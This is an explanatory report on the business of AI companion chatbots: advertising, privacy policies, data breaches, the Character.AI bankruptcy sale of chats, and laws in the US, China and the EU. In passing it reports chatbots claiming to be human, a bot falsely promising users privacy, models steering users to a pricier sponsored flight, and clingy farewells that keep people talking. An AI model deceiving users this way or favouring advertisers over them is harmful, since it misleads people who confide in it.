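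Outside researchers have not yet tested the most important promise. SE Ranking, a firm that sells ad-tracking tools, collected replies to 50,006 commercial prompts in the US in July and found ads on 26% of them, and on 29% of those in its healthcare category. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) stresses that these were shopping queries, not personal health conversations, so the figures don't show that OpenAI broke its rules. About 14% of the ads were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one, which suggests that the matching was fairly crude. A better test would be to send messages like the divorced woman's from many accounts, both directly and as asides, and count the ads.

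Using a similar method, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación and colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts to study who sees ads in ChatGPT. Accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The system may have inferred income, or the accounts may have asked about different topics, some of which attract more advertisers.

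OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is only about a dollar a year for each weekly user, including subscribers who see no ads, but many of these users would never pay for a subscription. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

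In a panel of 409 people polled for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% expected to keep using free AI services that carried ads. Respondents also objected to companies using or selling their personal data without permission. The poll measured what people expected to do, not what they did, and had no questions specifically about emotional conversations.

OpenAI lists among its principles that it does not optimise for time spent, although ads give it the same incentive to do so as Meta. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed that Claude will carry no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its replies, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a survey of company policies in May 2026.

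### Advertisements woven into replies

With a label below the reply, people at least know that they are looking at an ad. In *Ads that talk back*, Brian Jay Tang, Kaiwen Sun and colleagues (2025) tested ads inside the replies themselves. They gave each of 179 people one of three chatbots: one without ads, one with unlabelled targeted ads in its replies, and one with labelled targeted ads in its replies. People had trouble detecting the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned that the replies contained advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

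Unlike the hook in the goodbye experiment, hidden ads provoke a backlash, but only after someone tells people about them. A company therefore has a commercial incentive to leave the label off, since it gets better ratings if nobody finds out. The participants had no history with the chatbot, though. A recommendation from a companion that has comforted someone for a year might be more persuasive, as Søgaard and colleagues would expect, or it might feel like a worse betrayal.

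In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compare two versions of a reply that contains an ad and answer separate questions about how smoothly each reads, how visible the ad is and which version seems less manipulative. Separate questions are useful because fitting smoothly into a reply may make an ad both pleasant to read and hard to notice.

Models often follow instructions that favour a company over its users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines a study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. The paper found that if the user added a request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, the sponsored recommendations failed in twelve models. This is useful to someone choosing a flight, but few people would ask for a table while confiding in an AI companion about a divorce.

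These experiments show what is possible, but OpenAI's current ads don't work this way. Companion apps are harder to check, partly because outside networks supply many of their ads. OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself, but a small app that relies on a network such as Kontext to do this has to share the conversation, or some description of it, with that network.

Advertisers may unknowingly be funding romantic role-play that they would never choose to advertise beside. Rijo reports that 60% of the companion apps in Deepsee.io's data had a store rating that made them accessible to minors. One "girlfriend" app used the identifier of a QR scanner, and another used that of a video editor. Automated ad-buying systems sort apps by these labels, which developers supply themselves.

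Some companion apps use much blunter advertising. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat. These ads are irritating, but they don't rely on anything the user has confided.

### What companion apps' policies allow

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in February 2024 and gave all of them its privacy warning. Ten of the 11 had policies that either allowed personal data to be shared or sold or didn't rule it out clearly enough for Mozilla. About half gave users no general right to delete their data.

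Rauh and colleagues found similar problems when they read the policies of the five apps they studied nearly two years later. Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". HiWaifu's policy was unclear about whether it shares users' messages with third parties, and Paradot's about how much control people have over tracking. The researchers also couldn't tell from the policies whether the companies train models on conversations. HiWaifu told subscribers that paying would help improve its language models, but didn't explain what happens to the messages of people who don't pay. All the apps except Replika could change their terms immediately and without notice.

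Linky's clause allows any purpose, so a user can't find out what the company does with her confessions or complain that it broke a promise. The clause doesn't show that Linky sells confessions to advertisers, and a small company may have copied broad wording to avoid legal trouble later. The large developers at least describe their default training and advertising in enough detail for someone to object.

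Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them what happens to what they confide. For *The Ticker Tape*, a 2026 account for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British body, Phillips asked characters on several companion services whether they were human. Some on Character.AI, Kindroid and Nastia said they were, while Pi's chatbot correctly said it was an AI. According to a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, Character.AI's chatbot tells users who ask whether their conversations are private that nothing is shared without explicit permission. The company's privacy policy permits disclosures that this answer leaves out.

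Phillips, a legal scholar who earlier reviewed 71 contracts from genetic-testing companies, sees a close parallel between the two industries. Both persuade people to hand over very personal information under terms few of them read. A well-known company in each industry has gone bankrupt while holding such information.

### Chats as an asset in a bankruptcy

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is seeking to sell nearly all its assets. According to the Trustee's filing, about 12 million people use the platform each month, spending an average of two hours a day on it. The Trustee asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company can sell users' data, and 39 states and Washington, D.C. supported the request.

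Under American bankruptcy law, whether a company can sell its users' personal information depends heavily on the privacy policy in force on the day it files. If that policy forbids transferring the information to an outside buyer, the court can approve a sale that violates the policy only after an ombudsman has reported and the court has held a hearing. Character Technologies argues that it needs no ombudsman because its policy permits the transfer. The company updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wants to see the earlier versions. The update may not have changed much, because a version from August 2025 already allowed the company to disclose "certain information" in a sale. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

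The feared sale of users' conversations has not happened so far. Disney, the first bidder, offered $20 million to license some of the bankrupt company's intellectual property, and its offer excludes user data and chats. Other buyers could bid for the rest. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December.

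Users don't all want the same thing done with their chats when an AI company is sold. Someone who told a character about her divorce because she believed the conversation was private would want the company to erase it before any sale. A user who still talks to that character every night needs a buyer to keep the platform running, and would probably want the new owner to receive her chats.

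## How intimate conversations get exposed

Imagine a woman called Marta who lives in a town of 100,000 people. In March she asks a chatbot to improve a birthday poem signed with her first name. In May she complains about her manager at the town library. In July she asks whether her Crohn's disease could explain why she feels so low. About 200 people in the town share her first name, 40 work at the library, and 500 have Crohn's. Someone who saw only one of these chats couldn't tell who had written it.

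Someone who saw all three chats under one account could almost certainly identify Marta. If 0.2% of people have that name, the chance that at least one of her 39 colleagues shares it is 1 − 0.998³⁹, or about 7.5%. Her name and workplace are therefore probably enough to identify her, and the third chat reveals her illness. Even if the library employed two Martas, a colleague might know which one had been ill.

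A chatbot company may hold years of conversations with millions of users, and a single mistake or theft can expose them all, whereas a friend who gossips can reveal only what they were told.

### Break-ins and open databases

Muah.AI, a site that offers AI girlfriends, promised customers "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication. Encrypting messages on their way to a server does not protect them from someone who breaks into the server. In September 2024 a hacker took the site's database, which linked 1.9 million email addresses to requests for AI-generated images, many of them sexual, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*. Some requests described child abuse. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) reports that the hacker called the platform "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and that its administrator blamed competitors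 for the attack.

Other companies left their data unprotected. The Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee and GiMe, ran a server that relayed messages, photos and purchase records in real time. The server had no password or other access control, so anyone who knew its address could see this data, as Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* explains. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found the server on 28 August 2025, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. It stayed open until mid-September, and both apps have since disappeared from the app stores, heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports.

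The largest leak of 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, a general-purpose "wrapper" app that passes messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini but stores the conversations itself. It kept them in Google Firebase, a storage service for app developers, with settings that let outsiders register as authenticated users and read other people's files. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher called Harry could access complete chat histories, including the names people had given their chatbots and some users' questions about how to kill themselves painlessly.

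| Service | Date | People affected | Data exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI | September 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses | Image requests | Break-in |
| Chattee and GiMe | August–September 2025 | Over 400,000 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos, purchases | Server without access controls |
| Chat & Ask AI | Reported in early 2026 | Over 25 million | 300 million messages | Misconfigured database |
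| Cuties AI | March 2026 | 144,000 email addresses | Image requests, links to the results | Breach, data posted on a hacking forum |
| My Lovely AI | April 2026 | Over 100,000 | Image requests, links to the results | Breach, data posted on a cybercrime forum |

The figures for Chat & Ask AI are uncertain. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives 406 million records and 18 million users. Depending on the count used, the leak held between 12 and 23 messages or records per person. The smaller Chattee and GiMe leak held about 108 messages per person, so it exposed far more about each user.

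Codeway, which makes Chat & Ask AI, fixed the fault in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). But Harry found the same fault in 103 of the 200 iOS apps he scanned. The security firm Oversecured's audit of companion apps, *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, places every weakness it found in the wrapper, not in the model provider's systems. Oversecured has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but the Chat & Ask AI leak supports its point that people may trust a famous model while a much less careful developer stores their messages.

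Chat logs can be exposed without evidence that anyone malicious copied them. In October 2026, Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI platform 302.ai in open storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access.

### Blackmail

The clearest reports of blackmail come from the Muah.AI breach, though the details are thin. Within days of the news, criminals were reportedly using the data for extortion. Malwarebytes cautioned that the threats might be based only on the leaked email addresses, without any knowledge of what each person had typed. Many users had signed up with addresses that contained their real names. *The muah.ai data breach*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes reports of criminals contacting IT staff and demanding access to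 their employers' systems instead of money.

Partners can also use a leak to check on each other. After a 404 Media journalist reported on the breach, someone emailed the journalist wanting to check whether their boyfriend was in the data, according to the site's *Behind the Blog*.

Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* tells users of My Lovely AI to expect blackmail, because nearly 70,000 of the 113,000 leaked prompts carried a user ID. It does not document any cases of blackmail.

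In 2020, a criminal who had obtained the stolen records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients individually to blackmail them for about €200 each. Companion chats often contain the same sort of material as therapy records.

### Chats that users made public

In 2025 three large companies exposed private conversations through their sharing features. A shared chat is a web page with an unguessable address. Anyone who has the address can open the page, and if the company lets search engines list it, strangers can find it through a search.

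ChatGPT users who shared a chat could tick a box to let search engines find it. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, some of them about trauma and mental health. The pages didn't show account names, but some users had typed in details that could identify them. OpenAI removed the option within a day, saying it had created too many chances for people to share things by accident, and worked to get the pages out of search results. This didn't delete copies that others had already saved, and one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

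Pressing Grok's share button published the chat at an address that search engines could list, without telling users or asking them to opt in. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Grok's maker, xAI, didn't answer Forbes's questions.

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public "Discover" feed. Users had to press two buttons to post there, but by June journalists were finding posts about medical problems and legal trouble that users plainly hadn't meant to publish. Some appeared under names that led to an Instagram profile. Meta said chats stayed private unless people chose to share them, and then added a clearer warning. It is unknown how many people posted by mistake.

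### Extensions and trackers

A browser extension can read a conversation even if the chatbot company protects it well, because the text has to appear on the user's screen. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about six million users, had been collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. Similar extensions from the same publisher brought the total to about eight million users. The extension inserted a script into the chatbot's page, copied each message and reply, and sent them to its own servers, whether or not the VPN was switched on. Users could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension. Many had installed it for privacy, although its privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI conversations and shared data with an affiliated data broker.

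Trackers inside apps typically send advertising and analytics firms data on which device is using an app and when, which can reveal that someone has an AI girlfriend. In its 2024 review of romantic chatbots, Mozilla counted an average of 2,663 trackers per minute of use, though most of that average came from one app, Romantic AI, which had 24,354. The count doesn't show that the firms received users' conversations.

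### Courts and police

Deleting a chat doesn't erase it if a court has ordered the company to keep it. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On 13 May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free users and most paying individuals, but not customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans. For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that the affected users had deleted and could no longer see.

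OpenAI's obligation to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the ones it had already set aside. In November the court also ordered it to give the New York Times's side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The users who had these conversations were not parties to the case, and very few of them were probably discussing the newspaper.

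Police can also request chats, separately from the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data and handed over information from 132 accounts, a tiny number for a service of its size. In October 2025, Forbes described the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. Investigators believed the suspect ran a child-abuse site. He had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT.

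Since 1996, US federal courts have recognised a privilege that generally keeps what patients tell a psychotherapist out of evidence. No equivalent privilege exists for conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged this in July 2025 and said he thought it should change. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its maker's privacy policy allowed disclosure.

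Some chatbots have falsely told users that their conversations are private. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), a Character.AI "therapist" tested by two consumer groups promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". A user who believed this might confide something that a prosecutor, or a spouse's divorce lawyer, could later obtain.

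### What removing names achieves

Companies sometimes release conversations deliberately, as Chai did with its dataset of partial conversations. Researchers need real data to check companies' claims about their chatbots. The risk to users depends on what remains in the conversations after the company removes the names.

In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries by 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local landscapers and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

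People reveal more in chatbot conversations than in searches, and software struggles to remove the sensitive details. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined real chatbot conversations and found that tools for detecting names, addresses and similar details miss much of what is sensitive, such as sexual preferences and drug habits. If a request for a birthday poem mentions Marta, a library and an illness, deleting her name would leave the other two details in place. A language model could still guess the writer's town or age from other remarks, as Staab and colleagues' experiment with Reddit comments suggests.

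Separating a user's conversations from one another often protects the user better than deleting names. Marta's three chats identify her only if a reader can tell that one person wrote them. AOL's ID numbers kept each user's searches linked in this way. But a single long companion chat can contain all three facts, and splitting it would make it much less useful for studying relationships. Chai's dataset could expose some users this way, although this harm has not been documented.

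### When the company changes hands

Since October, Character.AI has found a buyer for its platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer would receive the accounts and chat histories of adults, but not of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

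Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its opening bid of $10 million. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the original terms. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. The data also included IP addresses and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, and the agreement didn't restrict how the buyer could use the data or pass it on, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Oregon's attorney general added that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete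 data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Excluding minors' accounts addresses the states' most serious objection. Character.AI has announced that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is weaker protection than a condition in a court order.

Character.AI also denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says the chats are moving so that users can keep their characters and histories, and the low price makes this plausible. The $32 million comes to about $1.70 for each of roughly 19 million adult American accounts, and it also buys the brand, the apps and the models. The blackmailer in Finland demanded more than a hundred times as much from each patient. The chats may therefore be in more danger from a thief who breaks into the new owner's systems than from the new owner's plans.

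The court can attach conditions to a sale in bankruptcy, so a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* overstates the case in calling bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The court has also now ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review the transfer of Character.AI's chat logs, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025, and its buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policies. Phillips notes that an earlier leak had contributed to the financial trouble that led to 23andMe's bankruptcy.

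Closure wouldn't necessarily be safer for users. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI had said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable offer. Users would have lost their characters at once, but switching off an app doesn't erase its database. Someone still has to delete the chats and any backups, and the company may have no staff left to do it.

### Which protections help

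The simplest protection is for companies to delete messages sooner. If a user sends 30 messages a day, a thief can take about 55,000 of them from a company that keeps messages for five years, but at most 900 from one that deletes each message after 30 days. Early deletion also limits what police can obtain and what a bankrupt company can sell. It would have helped less with Chattee and GiMe, because their server exposed messages as people sent them. A court order can also suspend deletion.

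Companies can also store email addresses separately from chats, so that someone who steals one file doesn't automatically know whose fantasies are in it. Muah.AI's breach was so dangerous because the company stored the two together.

A model that runs on the user's own phone or computer doesn't need to send the conversation anywhere. This leaves no company database to target, although someone who gets hold of the device may still be able to read the chats. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, which may converse less well.

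Encryption is harder to apply to chatbots than to messages between people. In end-to-end encryption, only the two phones have the keys, so the company forwards messages it can't read. With a chatbot, the company's server is one of the two ends, because the model has to read the message to answer it. Encrypting the stored chats helps if someone steals a disk, but the company usually holds the key, so an intruder who gains control of its systems can still read them, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

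Some newer services process messages in a sealed part of the server's hardware that the operator can't look into. Before sending a message, the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Apple introduced such a system in 2024, and Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, also uses one. Users still have to trust the hardware, and no such system can stop a browser extension from copying the screen.

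Deleting conversations quickly conflicts with selling a companion on its memory. Character.AI's users talk to characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). If the company deleted everything after 30 days, many users would consider the product broken.

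A companion doesn't need full transcripts to seem to remember. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, summaries of past chats were enough to make people feel that the AI remembered them. A company could delete the transcripts and keep only a page of notes, but anyone who stole that page would find the user's name, workplace and illness together. It would be safer to keep the notes on the user's phone, or encrypt them with a key that only the user holds, and send the model just the lines it needs for each reply. The company would then have no archive to train on or sell, but a user who lost both the phone and the key would also lose the companion's memory of them.

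## Laws and business models that change the incentive

In an earlier example, a warmer character cut an app's monthly churn from 20% to 15%, which raised the value of each subscriber from $40 to about $53. A law or a promise changes that company's incentive if it shrinks the extra $13 or makes it more expensive to earn. Many measures do neither. For example, requiring the company to show a suicide hotline to users in crisis may save lives, but the company still profits just as much from the warmer character.

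| What the measure touches | Example | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot says | Refer suicidal users to a crisis line | None, but it limits the worst results |
| Who may use it | No virtual partners for minors | Removes it for minors, if age checks work |
| How it works | No obstructing users who want to leave | Takes away one way of acting on it |
| What data it may use | Separate consent before training on sensitive chats | Makes disclosures less valuable |
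| How the company earns | No choosing adverts from what users confide | Takes away part of the reward |

### California, New York and Utah

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can respond in a human-like way, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service and similar tasks. ChatGPT can do all three things in the definition, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots.

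New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. As Rijo explains, it covers systems that remember users between sessions, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore avoid the law by stopping its chatbot from asking the unprompted questions, which gives companies a small reason to drop a technique that gets people to confide.

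The New York and California laws both require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. In New York, companies must also remind every user, at the start of each session and every three hours, that they are talking to an AI, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. California requires such a notice for most users only where a reasonable person would be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Because these duties apply only to users known to be minors, companies have a reason not to find out who is one.

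Few people will see these three-hour reminders, since the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter and two hours a day on Character.AI.

An early version of California's bill would have addressed the incentive by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, TechCrunch reported in September 2025. Under the law they passed, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A $1,000 award would cancel the gain from 75 of the subscribers in the example above. But a company that shows its notices and follows its crisis protocol can avoid that risk without limiting how clingy its characters are.

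Utah's House Bill 452 (2025) targets revenue much more directly. With some exceptions, it bans companies that run mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, or using it to choose which adverts to show them. However, it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so a companion chatbot that comforts someone every night after a divorce may fall outside it.

Other states have followed with their own measures. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that restrict companion platforms. A bill in the New York State Senate would ban features considered unsafe for minors, regulating design as well as speech. Some of these laws may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

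### Inquiries and lawsuits

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they test for harm and what they do with personal information. The companies include Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It does not appear to have published any findings, but the companies' records could show whether emotionally attached users renew their subscriptions more often.

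A separate FTC investigation became public on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links it to general concern about AI's dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices and could demand information, but has not described the conduct it is examining. The investigation may have nothing to do with emotional closeness.

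Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on the 14th, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. In Pennsylvania, the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms.

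Lawsuits like these make the worst outcomes expensive for companies. A company can respond by getting better at spotting crises while still encouraging other users to grow attached. Its incentive would change more if a court ruled that designing a product to create dependence is a defect, because the company could then owe damages for its product's ordinary design. A settlement ends a case before a court can rule on that question.

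### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies may not pander to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not psychologically manipulate people into unreasonable decisions, or make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence.

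The rules don't define dependence or forbid companies from aiming for long conversations. A company that trained its chatbot as Chai did could argue that it was trying to entertain people, not make them dependent.

Other provisions are more concrete:

- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not use further conversation to hold them back.
- Companies must remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must show an extra notice to users who seem dependent.
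- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
- Users can copy and delete their chats. Companies generally need consent to pass chats to others, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them.

The first of these would outlaw the "before you go" message, the farewell that kept people talking longest in De Freitas's experiment. The right to copy chats could change the incentive even more. In an earlier example, a user stayed with a companion she liked less because a rival was worth $48 more to her over a year but switching would have cost her $60. If taking her chats with her cut that cost to $40, she would switch, and the company would have to offer something better to keep her.

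The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $15,000 for serious violations, or $30,000 if they harm someone's life or health. The higher fine equals the gain from 2,250 subscribers in the example above. But regulators can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check that companion apps have passed their safety assessments. For most companies, losing the app would be a far greater threat than the fine.

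### What happened after July

Chen Liang, a Chinese law dean quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), predicted that companies would turn from maximising engagement to making healthier products. Several of the largest removed custom characters instead. Tencent removed them from its assistant Yuanbao in June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, as *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports. Doubao's users had until 15 October before their data became unrecoverable in the app.

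ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, which is devoted to AI characters, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Companies have less reason to pay for assessments and age checks on a general-purpose assistant, because most people don't use it for companionship. The rules may therefore push companionship out of assistants and into apps that depend on it for income, whose makers have the strongest incentive to encourage attachment.

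For some users, the rules caused the kind of loss that makes dependence dangerous. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and told the Associated Press that the replacement app wasn't the same. Others deleted the apps in protest. These reports come from the first weeks under the rules, so it is too early to know whether fewer people are becoming dependent or whether users have found other companions.

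Beijing probably has motives besides users' wellbeing for restricting AI companions. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites reports that Beijing fears AI partners will further reduce the birth rate. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, says officials want people "to be in actual, real-world relationships". Under a rule written for that purpose, a companion could count as harmful even if it makes its user happier.

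### Replika's fine and European law

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained that processing properly and had no way to check users' ages when the authority first intervened in February 2023. The age checks Luka added later were still flawed. At the exchange rate of the time, the fine equalled the gain from about 420,000 subscribers in the example above, which was large enough to matter to a company of Replika's size. But Luka could comply by fixing its paperwork and age checks, without making Replika encourage attachment any less. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, which bears more directly on the value of what users confide.

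The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, even if the company did not intend that effect. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

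A clingy goodbye that takes up 82 seconds of someone's time would probably not count as significant harm. A thousand of them might contribute to such harm, but a regulator would have to show which ones changed the user's decisions. Eom and colleagues make a similar point about the Act as a whole, arguing that its drafters were mainly thinking of AI that performs tasks, whereas the harms of companionship build up over weeks and months.

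The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. It follows a 2024 review that found EU consumer law wasn't dealing well enough with dark patterns and addictive design, and the Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the European Parliament also passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, unless parents consent. The Act won't be binding until Parliament and the member states agree on a text. If it restricts designs that prolong use, it could affect ordinary attachment as well as extreme cases.

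### What companies have promised

Companies can also change their own incentives. Anthropic's pledge to keep adverts out of Claude removes one reason to want long conversations, but the company, like any subscription business, still has a reason to keep people from leaving. The pledge costs Anthropic relatively little, because it earns most of its money from business customers. Anthropic could also reconsider, though it has said it would explain its reasons. OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, and ChatGPT had ads 21 months later.

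OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025 but doesn't appear to have published data on whether people take the breaks. It has also added alerts to parents and an option to warn a trusted contact in a crisis. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a small test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no alert during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test is too small to show how often the alerts fail, but it does show that parents who have the feature won't always be warned.

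Character.AI made a more expensive promise in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. State attorneys general reported a year later that minors held about a tenth of its American accounts. If minors used the service as much as adults did, Character.AI gave up about a tenth of its American audience. The age limit also protected the company, which was facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Character.AI did not delete what minors had already confided, which is why their chats came up in its bankruptcy.

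Some companies go further and become public-benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' profits. This allows them to put users first but doesn't require it. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so users can't. OpenAI's main business took this form in October 2025 and started showing ads four months later, while Anthropic has the same form and no ads. According to CNBC, Musk's xAI gave up the status in 2024, a year before it launched its companion characters. Flourish, the one app in De Freitas's audit with no manipulative farewells, is a public-benefit corporation, but it is also a wellbeing app, which may explain its result better.

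Training is the most direct way for a company to reduce dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT to encourage real-world relationships when users showed signs of relying on it emotionally. By its own count, replies that fell short of its own standard in such conversations had dropped by about 80%. The change may also have made ChatGPT less appealing, since Nick Turley told staff that same month that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. If users do like such a model less, a company that trains for long-term wellbeing risks losing them to one that doesn't. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

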